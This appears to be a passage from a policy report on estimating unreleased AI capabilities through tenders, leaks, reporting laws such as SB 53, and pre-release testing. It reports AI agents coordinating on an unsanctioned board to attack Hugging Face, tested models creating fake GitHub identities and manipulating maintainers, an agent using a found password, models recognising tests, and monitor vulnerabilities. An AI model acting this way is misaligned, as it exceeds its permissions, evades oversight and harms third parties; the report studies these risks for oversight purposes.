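One of the three was an August 2024 tender from a research institute of China's state shipbuilding company. The institute wanted tools for science and technology intelligence and asked for an "OpenAI interface", from which Haver infers that it was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. But the phrase may refer only to the interface's format, which many developers copy so that customers can switch models easily.

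The records were better at showing how fast the PLA took up a new model. The first references to DeepSeek appeared in February 2025, weeks after the release of R1, and by late May there were more than 150 (some were repeat mentions of the same document). However, the records did not show whether anyone was using DeepSeek for intelligence.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined a much larger set of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It found the requests strikingly explicit about sensitive subjects such as cyber operations, probably because the PLA wanted to reach commercial companies that had never worked for it. Most budgets were small and most deadlines were short, often three to six months, which suggests the requests were for experiments and prototypes. A request shows only that the buyer wanted something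 on a certain date, and the buyer may never have received it.

These sources leave out classified purchases, so they might never reveal a secret frontier model that a state organisation built for itself. They are also becoming harder to use. Probasco and colleagues studied requests that are no longer online, and they withhold references to individual documents, so their findings are difficult to check. A New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald in 2025 reports that China had spent two years tightening control over information about what its military and intelligence agencies obtain. An analyst should therefore save copies of public tenders, and shouldn't read a fall in their number as a fall in purchases.

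### Is the claim promotion?

Companies, universities and officials have reasons to exaggerate. In early 2026 a Chinese firm, Jing'an, boasted on social media that it had locked onto more than 100 American warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US officials and former analysts doubted that such firms could penetrate American stealth communications, though they worried about the firms' intentions.

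An analyst should first work out the least impressive way a boast like this could be true. Jing'an described cross-checking large amounts of ship and flight data. Anyone can buy much of this data, so the firm could have recorded 100,000 movements without intercepting anything secret. Analysts may therefore learn little about the firm's technology from the claim, even if it is accurate.

When a claim implies a certain amount of hardware, an analyst can check it by calculating what that hardware could do. Hannas and colleagues describe Wuhan's two main computing centres as supporting the training of frontier models. They put the AI centre's capacity at 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10^17 operations per second. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so if the figure refers to the same kind of arithmetic, the centre was equal to about 400 H100s. In 90 days at 35% utilisation,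 it could have performed roughly 10^24 FLOP, about 5% of GPT-4's training compute. The centre could serve local businesses and train modest models, but it could not have trained a frontier model by itself in a reasonable time. The whole city was expected to have a capacity of 30 exaflops in 2025, equal to perhaps 30,000 H100s spread over several sites.

A statement is also better evidence when the person making it would lose something if it were false. A seller risks almost nothing by exaggerating in a brochure. DataExa, a Chinese defence contractor, advertises what it calls China's first military large model and claims that it serves over 70 kinds of military task. Haver did not try to verify technical claims like these, and she warns that sellers probably overstate how well their products work. A tender is better evidence because a buyer intends to spend money, and a published result naming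 the winning bidder is better still.

A self-interested claim can still be accurate. OpenAI had a strong incentive to exaggerate its lead over China before R1, but release dates later supported its estimate.

Deliberate deception is harder to detect than boasting. Chinese military researchers have warned that rivals could use generative AI to produce fake technical documents that mislead Chinese analysts, and Haver points out that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to Western analysts. A forger can produce 50 consistent documents almost as easily as one, so agreement among documents is weak evidence. A match between a document and something expensive to fake, such as a building or a power line, is much stronger evidence. News articles that all repeat one company's post count as a single source.

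### When nothing appears

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses and almost nothing on fission, although it had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics. The best-known people in the field had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he told Stalin so in a letter.

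He was right, since American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. Flerov could infer this because he knew how much the field normally published and who its leading authors were, and because those authors had stopped publishing on fission at about the same time in different laboratories. But he couldn't tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. They did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942. Soviet spies had obtained British documents on the bomb in 1941, and these contained far more than Flerov could infer from a library.

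The same inference is much weaker for AI companies, because they routinely keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory has started a secret project, and an 80% chance that it would stop publishing if it had. If only 20% of laboratories without a secret project stop publishing, silence raises the estimate from 5% to about 17%. If competition leads 60% of them to stop, silence raises it only to about 7%.

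Apparent silence can also be the observer's mistake. AGI papers from Xiamen became scarce for a while after the original project ended and then returned, but the university stayed off the survey's list. A missing topic is even harder to interpret than a missing author. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100 articles from 16 publications linked to the PLA and reports little discussion of uncontrolled AI or of the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. Wang and colleagues suggest that these may be blind spots. But the PLA may discuss these topics in documents it doesn't publish, and Wang and colleagues caution that academic journals may not reflect what the armed forces do.

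A discovery can stay secret without leaving a noticeable gap in published research, as happened in cryptography. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Academics in the US independently published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and these became the basis of secure communication on the internet. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in 1997. Nobody had been publishing on the subject in 1970, so GCHQ's secrecy caused no drop in publications that outsiders could have noticed.

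A few mathematicians working on paper were enough for the British discovery, and GCHQ made little use of it. A frontier model needs a data centre and a large staff, and daily use by its developer creates more chances for a leak. The comparison therefore fits training methods better than finished models. Buck and Anders report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which give the best model size and amount of training data for the available compute, before Google DeepMind published them. An outsider should expect to miss some secret methods altogether, and could miss a secret model for months.

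### Leaks and incidents

In July 2025 a staff member at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, accidentally exposed a key to at least 52 internal language models belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. AI Frontiers mentions the incident among the industry's security failures. Outsiders learned that xAI had many models it did not offer to the public under those names, but not how capable the models were. The list could include old versions, small models and several variants of the same model, so its length doesn't show how many were comparable to the public Grok. Using the key to test the models would have been unauthorised access, so analysts acting within the law could learn little beyond the number of models.

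Outsiders may also hear of a leak long after it happens. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, but the public did not find out until July 2024.

Information about an incident can emerge in stages, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack of 11–13 July 2026 on 16 July, when OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July, nine days after it began. On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

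On 16 July an outside analyst knew that someone had broken into Hugging Face, but the attackers could have been human. Once the attack was traced to OpenAI, it became evidence of what a company's agents could do to a real target. METR's report then gave the number of agents, which analysts needed to judge how much of the result came from each agent's skill and how much from running so many.

The information was 46 days old by the time of that report. At the recent public trend, the best models would have gained about 1.8 ECI points over those 46 days. An analyst should record such an incident under the date it happened, and keep the dates of discovery and disclosure separately. For an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the record also includes the date the government was notified, because OpenAI took time to discover what had happened and then more time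 to notify the Australian government. A government that relies on the developer for notice receives it only after both delays.

Incidents are a biased sample of the models companies have. They reveal models that escaped their limits or whose developer made a mistake. A more capable model under better control might produce no incidents, so a year without any is poor evidence that a company has nothing new.

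### What companies hear about one another

AI companies learn about rivals partly from the same papers and leaks as everyone else, and partly from employees who have friends at the other companies. Buck and Anders say some companies are good at tracking rumours about competitors, and Buck often hears the best gossip about one company from people at another. Researchers he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employer would approve of, but others have volunteered what seemed to be important trade secrets.

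This network has large gaps. OpenAI was at first secretive about the training method behind o1, the most important new method of the period. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about it. If so, OpenAI misjudged what its closest rivals knew, despite their shared friends and former colleagues. Most people in the field, including employees of American AI companies, also seem to have underestimated DeepSeek's V3 model before its release.

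Even insiders can misjudge their own models. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it. Someone who has used an unreleased model can reliably report that it exists and what colleagues use it for, but their opinion of how good it is deserves less weight, especially if they have seen only a few impressive results.

Three people at three companies may all have heard the same rumour from one engineer, so an analyst should ask each how they know. A first-hand account of a particular task is better evidence than several confident reports that a model is "incredible". Buck and Anders expect less gossip if AI starts to speed up research dramatically, because companies would then have more reason to keep their staff quiet.

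### Intelligence agencies

States can go beyond public sources by recruiting people, intercepting communications and entering computer networks. Little is publicly known about how well they do this against AI developers. American agencies have disclosed more about their own use of AI. For example, the CIA has a tool that simulates foreign leaders to help analysts explore how they might act, according to the NZ Herald.

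Public assessments of foreign AI mostly cover strategy. In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national plan to replace the US as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China had announced much the same ambition in 2017, so the public version of the assessment added little, though the classified version may have contained more.

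Recent instructions to US intelligence agencies have come closer to addressing what rivals can build. In October 2024, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority, mainly to protect American companies from theft. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, recommended prioritizing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It recommended that the intelligence agencies share this work with the Department of Energy, CAISI and White House staff. It also called for regular comparisons of how far the US and its rivals had adopted AI in their security services.

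Including CAISI makes sense because an intelligence officer who obtains a document about a model may not be able to judge its technical claims, while CAISI has tested the same developer's public models. But the plan sets priorities but no performance standards for the agencies, and the public cannot tell whether the agencies know more about Chinese models now than when R1 appeared.

Intelligence is also difficult to share with AI companies, whose engineers are best able to interpret a fragment of training code or a reported test score. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the US government had long refused to pass foreign intelligence to private companies, partly because it could not divide the benefit fairly among them.

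People can also provide information openly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report by MIRI researchers, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. An interviewer can ask about models, their development and chip production, whereas most technical checks cover only one of these. However, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are strongly committed to cooperating. Without an international agreement, interviews depend on the developer's consent or on laws that protect employees who talk.

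## Laws that require developers to report internal models

California requires the largest AI developers to report regularly on the risks of models they use internally, even if they never release them. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. EU law probably covers some internal models, while China's rules on generative AI exclude internal models. Reporting laws let a government learn about these models without waiting for a leak, but a developer can comply with a report so brief that it reveals little about what a model can do.

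### What each law requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That threshold is about five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

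Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, such a company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The danger counts only if it involves the model helping someone create a weapon such as a bioweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. A model far ahead of its rivals in mathematics but no better at hacking might therefore barely be mentioned in the summary.

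The company must also publish a framework that describes how it manages these risks. It must publish a report on a particular model only when it "deploys" the model, which means giving outsiders access to it, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card. Whether the card was late under SB 53 would depend on whether the partners were mainly evaluating the model or securing their own software.

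New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York amended its act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries. Illinois's will go to its emergency management agency, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

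The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal models. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Most of these duties concern models that a company places on the market. But under Recital 97, a company also counts as placing its own model on the market if it builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) concludes that this would cover most models used internally, because developers connect them to tools and infrastructure. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

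Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to submit a detailed report on each model when they place it on the market, including how the model is used to develop other models. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the European AI Office to receive little more than the company's general safety framework. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which an internal model can count as on the market and would then need the detailed report. Until a regulator or court settles the question, analysts can't be sure that the AI Office has detailed reports on internal models.

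China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could therefore use a secret model for its own research without filing anything under these rules, although officials might learn of the model in other ways.

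| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model above 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; coverage of internal use untested | Service to the public |
| Content for an internal model | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Same | Same | General framework; detailed report if the model counts as on the market | Nothing |
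| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | European AI Office | None |
| Timing | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Same | Same | When the model goes on the market | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | None for internal models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for internal models |
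| What the public sees | The framework | The framework | The framework and an audit summary | Little | Nothing |

A summary every three months is infrequent, given that developers probably hold models for two to four months before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement, which could fit entirely between two quarterly summaries.

The quarterly summaries may not reach the federal government either. SB 53 allows California to send it incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. A federal analyst who wants a summary should probably ask the developer for a copy.

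### Three ways a model can escape

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the American and European rules. They also examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025.

**Unclear scope.** In California and New York, a developer's framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines extensive use. If 200 researchers worked with a new model all day and used its code in the next training run, the developer could call this research and postpone the review indefinitely. The federal bill would ban developers from deploying models without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so the ban would never affect a model that the developer kept in-house.

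The revenue threshold creates another gap in coverage. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product as of July 2026, is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. Unless it or a company that controls it has that much, it does not have to give California a framework or quarterly summaries, however capable its model is. It must still report serious incidents if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

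**Continuous change.** A developer might assess a model in January, train it further on the company's own code throughout February and connect it to new tools each week. By March, the model could do work that the January version could not. If the developer classes each change as minor, it does not have to provide an update before the next quarterly summary, which may still rely on the January assessment. The EU's code requires an update when capabilities change materially, but the developer again decides what is material.

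A company could train a model in a rented data centre, use it only for its own research and never mention it. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand the model's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. California has no register of developers. New York will require large developers to register every two years, which will identify the companies but not their models.

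The EU has a partial remedy that Kwon and Casper don't discuss. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which can happen before training ends. Of these laws, this one comes closest to giving early warning about a particular model, if it covers models the developer doesn't plan to sell.

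Regulators can also use chip counts to decide which companies to ask about internal models. At 35% utilisation, a developer needs about 37,000 H100s to reach California's threshold in 90 days. Any company with that many chips in one place is worth asking, even if it has never released a model.

SB 53 requires developers to report only critical safety incidents, which generally involve death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents' conduct met that exception.

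If it did, the 15 days would have started when OpenAI discovered the incident. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, the deadline would have been 4 August, three weeks before METR published its findings. A 72-hour deadline, like those in New York and Illinois, would have been 23 July.

### What a useful report contains

The state laws leave the content of the summaries almost entirely to the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories and discuss what a developer risks by answering each.

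They want developers to explain how the capabilities of internal models relate to those of public ones, and where internal models are far ahead, for example in hacking. They also ask for scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering. Outsiders could then see a sudden jump in ability and which models are shaping the next generation. The disclosures could also alert a rival to a new training run long before release. A developer can reduce that risk by telling regulators first and the public later. The benchmarks are expensive to run well, and the best models may soon score too high for the results to distinguish between them.

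Questions about usage cover a model's tasks and how much it does without supervision. The answers help outsiders judge how much damage an internal accident could do and whether internal models are speeding up research. But they may also show competitors where in the training process a company has found a use for AI, and a company that admits to little human oversight can expect bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish general descriptions, such as "coding assistance", and give regulators the details.

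Safety mitigations are the most sensitive category, because describing how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or the model itself, avoid detection. But outside scrutiny can also improve the monitoring. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues think companies can openly describe how they train models to behave well, but should share the details of monitors and filters only with trusted reviewers.

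Governance includes who may use a model, which uses the company forbids and how staff can raise concerns. Outsiders can use this information to judge the risk from insiders and how few people control a powerful system. However, a company that has to publish its failings may stop looking for them or excuse them by pointing to a laxer competitor. Confidential reviews would give companies less reason to do either.

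If a company won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues suggest prioritising four: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training pipeline human experts review. Only the capability question directly helps estimate the company's lead. They also considered asking how long each model had been in use but gave it lower priority. That ranking is reasonable for a safety regulator, but an analyst estimating release delays would want to know how long each model had been in use first.

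Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), organise a developer's risk report around two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses it. For each, the developer should examine whether the model or employee could cause serious harm (means), would be inclined to (motive), and would be able to under the company's controls (opportunity). Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that the means are lacking to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable.

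Some of the guide's proposed measures would be valuable for estimating capabilities. These include the share of the company's own software tasks that the model can complete, the computing power spent on AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, and the cost of running models for AI research compared with researchers' salaries. A rise in these figures could reveal an acceleration in AI research months before its results reached a public model.

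The guide recommends that developers submit a new report within 14 days of any change that significantly undermines their previous argument that internal use is safe, with quarterly reports as a backstop. Giving staff access to Mythos Preview on 24 February would probably have counted as such a change. A regulator would then have known about the model by 10 March, 16 days before the leak and four weeks before the announcement.

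Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and to explain any missing evidence. Without that explanation, a regulator can't tell whether a developer skipped a test for a good reason or left out a bad result.

### A sample report

The report below applies both sets of advice to an imaginary model, Heron 3, from an imaginary company. It covers July to September 2026.

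| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 3, unreleased successor to the public Heron 2; training compute 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Dates | Pretraining ended 2 June; first staff use 13 July; general staff use 27 July; no release planned |
| Access | 1,900 staff; 40 may use a version without safeguards |
| Capabilities | Completes 71% of a sample of our own software tasks (Heron 2: 52%) and a 32-step simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Heron 2: 1 of 10) |
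| Uses | Writes training code, runs experiments and produces training data; works for up to nine hours without human direction |
| Computing power | 35% of all computing power for running models internally |
| Human review | Experts review 64% of changes to the training pipeline, selected by risk |
| Safeguards | We log all sessions, and a second model checks them. In a test, it missed 3 of 50 planted attempts to copy protected files |
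| Incidents | On 9 August an agent used a colleague's password that it found in a file. It did not reach any outside system. We have removed stored passwords from the files agents can read |
| Change since last report | We previously argued that our models could not complete a long network attack. This no longer holds. We sent an updated safety argument on 24 July |
| Strongest counterargument | Heron 3 recognised 18% of our behaviour tests as tests, so its good results may overstate how safely it acts |
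| Omitted | Biology trial with human volunteers, because Heron 3 scored no higher than Heron 2 on our screening questions |
| Confidential annex | Staff vetting, access controls and security breaches |

From this report, an analyst could calculate that staff had used the model for 79 days by the end of September, which corresponds to about 3 ECI points of progress at the recent public trend. The analyst would raise that figure if the entries on uses and human review showed that the model was speeding up research. The result on simulated networks would justify a separate, larger estimate for hacking.

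A much shorter summary would probably satisfy SB 53. The company could say that it had assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use under its framework and found it low, without naming the model or giving any scores.

### Catching false or late reports

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. A developer that honestly underestimated its model would therefore not break this rule, and proving dishonesty would require internal evidence. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently check them.

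Illinois will require annual audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers must hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the company complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. This should expose a missing summary or an ignored procedure. But an auditor could confirm that the company followed its own testing rules without knowing whether the tests were hard enough to show what the model could do.

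The audits will also come late. A false summary from early 2027 might go unchecked until 2028. At the recent rate, the public frontier would have advanced by about 14 ECI points by then. California's SB 53 does not require audits, although an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier version that would have required them annually from 2030.

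A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that California classes as large. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. The American fines are too small to deter a company that sees a commercial advantage in secrecy, so damage to the company's reputation probably matters more. In California, only the Attorney General can sue. A developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one.

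Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a summary is false. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

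This protection does not cover engineers who train models but have no safety role, even though they may well know more than the safety staff about how capable a new model is. California's general whistleblower law still protects them for reporting a breach of SB 53, but not necessarily for warning about a danger that breaks no law. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in New York's act. Illinois strengthens internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

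The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects current staff, former employees and contractors. But if the Act doesn't cover a purely internal model, hiding one may not be a breach. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report serious dangers from AI, or security failures that could let foreigners steal it, even if no law has been broken.

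A regulator can also check old summaries against what companies publish later. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in the first quarter of 2026. If the company's summary for that quarter didn't mention a substantial change in its internal models, the Office of Emergency Services would have good reason to ask why.

### Objections to reporting

Developers worry that reports will expose trade secrets. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law. These protections address most of this concern, because a regulator can learn that a model exists and how it performs without learning how the company trained it.

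A stronger concern is that a regulator's files would help thieves choose which company to target. A single office would hold notes on the best unreleased models of several companies, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into than the companies. An account of a company's weak points could be almost as useful to thieves as the model's weights, which the office would not hold. Delaney and colleagues recommend a separate confidential annex for information about insider threats, and they note that misbehaving AI systems might also read published reports. It would be safer still for the regulator to inspect the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and keep no copy.

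Critics also dismiss the reports as paperwork that reveals little, which is largely true of reports that do only what the law requires. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators can later use their written statements against them. That argument is more convincing for published frameworks than for confidential summaries, which few people will ever check against the facts. Akerman, a law firm, likens the Illinois approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. But outsiders can't read these summaries the way investors can read a company's accounts.

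The burden of reporting is a weaker objection. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company must list its internal models and set up a procedure. Later reports can reuse test results that the company already produces for system cards. Companies may also avoid some duplication if Congress acts, since California and Illinois can both accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of some of their own.

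### What developers have disclosed so far

A developer on California's default schedule would have sent three summaries by early October 2026. Outsiders can't tell how many arrived or what they contained. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents, but the law doesn't require one about the summaries.

The published frameworks are easier to judge. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but finds that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Anthropic has gone further with its risk reports, which already contain many of the items that Delaney and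 colleagues recommend.

The Future of Life Institute also asked companies about their internal rules. Five of the nine completed the survey, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI answered, as it had in the winter 2025 survey, that outside experts finished their safety tests only after it had deployed the model widely to its own staff. Another company said in 2026 that its outside tests came first, so developers can choose the order.

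OpenAI's view of internal deployment changed between the surveys. In winter it wrote that models at its highest risk level, "Critical", would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had none. By summer it thought internal use was already a concern at the lower "High" level for hacking, because a model with that skill might copy itself out or sabotage research. OpenAI described a monitoring system in which a reasoning model reads the full record of the company's standard internal coding agents and flags suspicious actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so an assurance about standard coding agents may not have covered them.

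The survey also covered whether companies had a written policy to notify authorities if a model exceeded their own limit for acceptable risk, even if they didn't plan to release it. OpenAI had no such policy. Google says in its framework that it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Regardless of these policies, the companies would have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such a model internally in their next quarterly summary to California.

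## Testing models before release

The summaries that California requires contain the developer's own measurements. In an independent test, someone else runs the model, so the result doesn't depend on whether the developer chose hard tasks and counted the failures honestly. An outside tester can also give the same tasks to models from several companies, which makes the models' scores comparable.

A test can show that a model is able to do something, but it seldom proves that the model can't. A tester with poor tools or too few attempts will get a lower score than the developer's own staff would, so an outside score is best read as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes the results less reliable.

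### What a tester needs

How much a test reveals depends on what the tester gets from the developer beforehand:

1. The most capable version inside the company. A test of the version that is about to go on sale reveals little about a better one that staff already use.
2. A copy without safeguards. Otherwise the tester can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. A tester who also wants to know whether customers could misuse the model needs the safeguarded copy as well.
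3. Enough time and computing power. A tester who can afford ten attempts won't find out what a model can do with thousands of agents, as in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem.
4. Repeat access as training continues, because a later version may be much better.
5. The right to publish without the developer's approval. If the developer can block a bad result, outsiders can't interpret the absence of one.

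Outside tests are usually run just before public release, a practice that comes from consumer products. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that crash tests before sale make sense for cars because the main danger is to the customer. An AI model, however, can do damage while it is still inside the company, if a thief copies it, an employee misuses it or the model sabotages research. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. An analyst estimating a company's lead would also want test results from that point.

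### How the existing arrangements compare

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, evaluates models for national security risks before deployment. AI Frontiers described these tests as voluntary in August 2025 and proposed extending them to earlier stages of development. As long as the tests are voluntary, CAISI needs the developer's agreement on which version it tests, when, and under what conditions.

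Britain's AISI also tests American models. In July 2026 it ran hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important safety filters turned off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and tried to manipulate people who maintain real programs. AISI is now building stricter network controls. Removing safeguards gives a better measurement, but the tester must then contain the model as carefully as its developer should.

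METR came closest to testing the best internal models in a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. METR did not tie the pilot to any product launch. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them hard to shut down.

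The fourth arrangement is the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026.

| Arrangement | Version tested | Safeguards | Time and repeat access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A model nearing deployment | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer |
| AISI | Two successive versions of Mythos Preview | Important cyber filters off in July 2026 | At least two rounds for Mythos Preview | Publishes scores |
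| METR's pilot | Best internal models of four companies | Access to raw reasoning | Four weeks; similar exercise tentatively planned for late 2026 | Companies could not veto the report, but could redact their own information or withdraw |
| Executive Order 14409 | As close to release as possible | Terms unpublished | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No duty to publish |

Anthropic's best model changed even during the four-week pilot. The company gave its staff Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after METR's assessment period began, so a tester who received only the best model available on the first day would have assessed the previous model.

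### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order specifies that its section on these measures does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

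Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one early draft would have made the vetting mandatory and that a later one allowed 90 days instead of 30. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying a launch. Sacks also wrote that the framework was meant only for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not incremental versions. This could leave a large gap, because a company could make several routine upgrades, each about the size of a typical two-month lead, without any of them counting as a step change.

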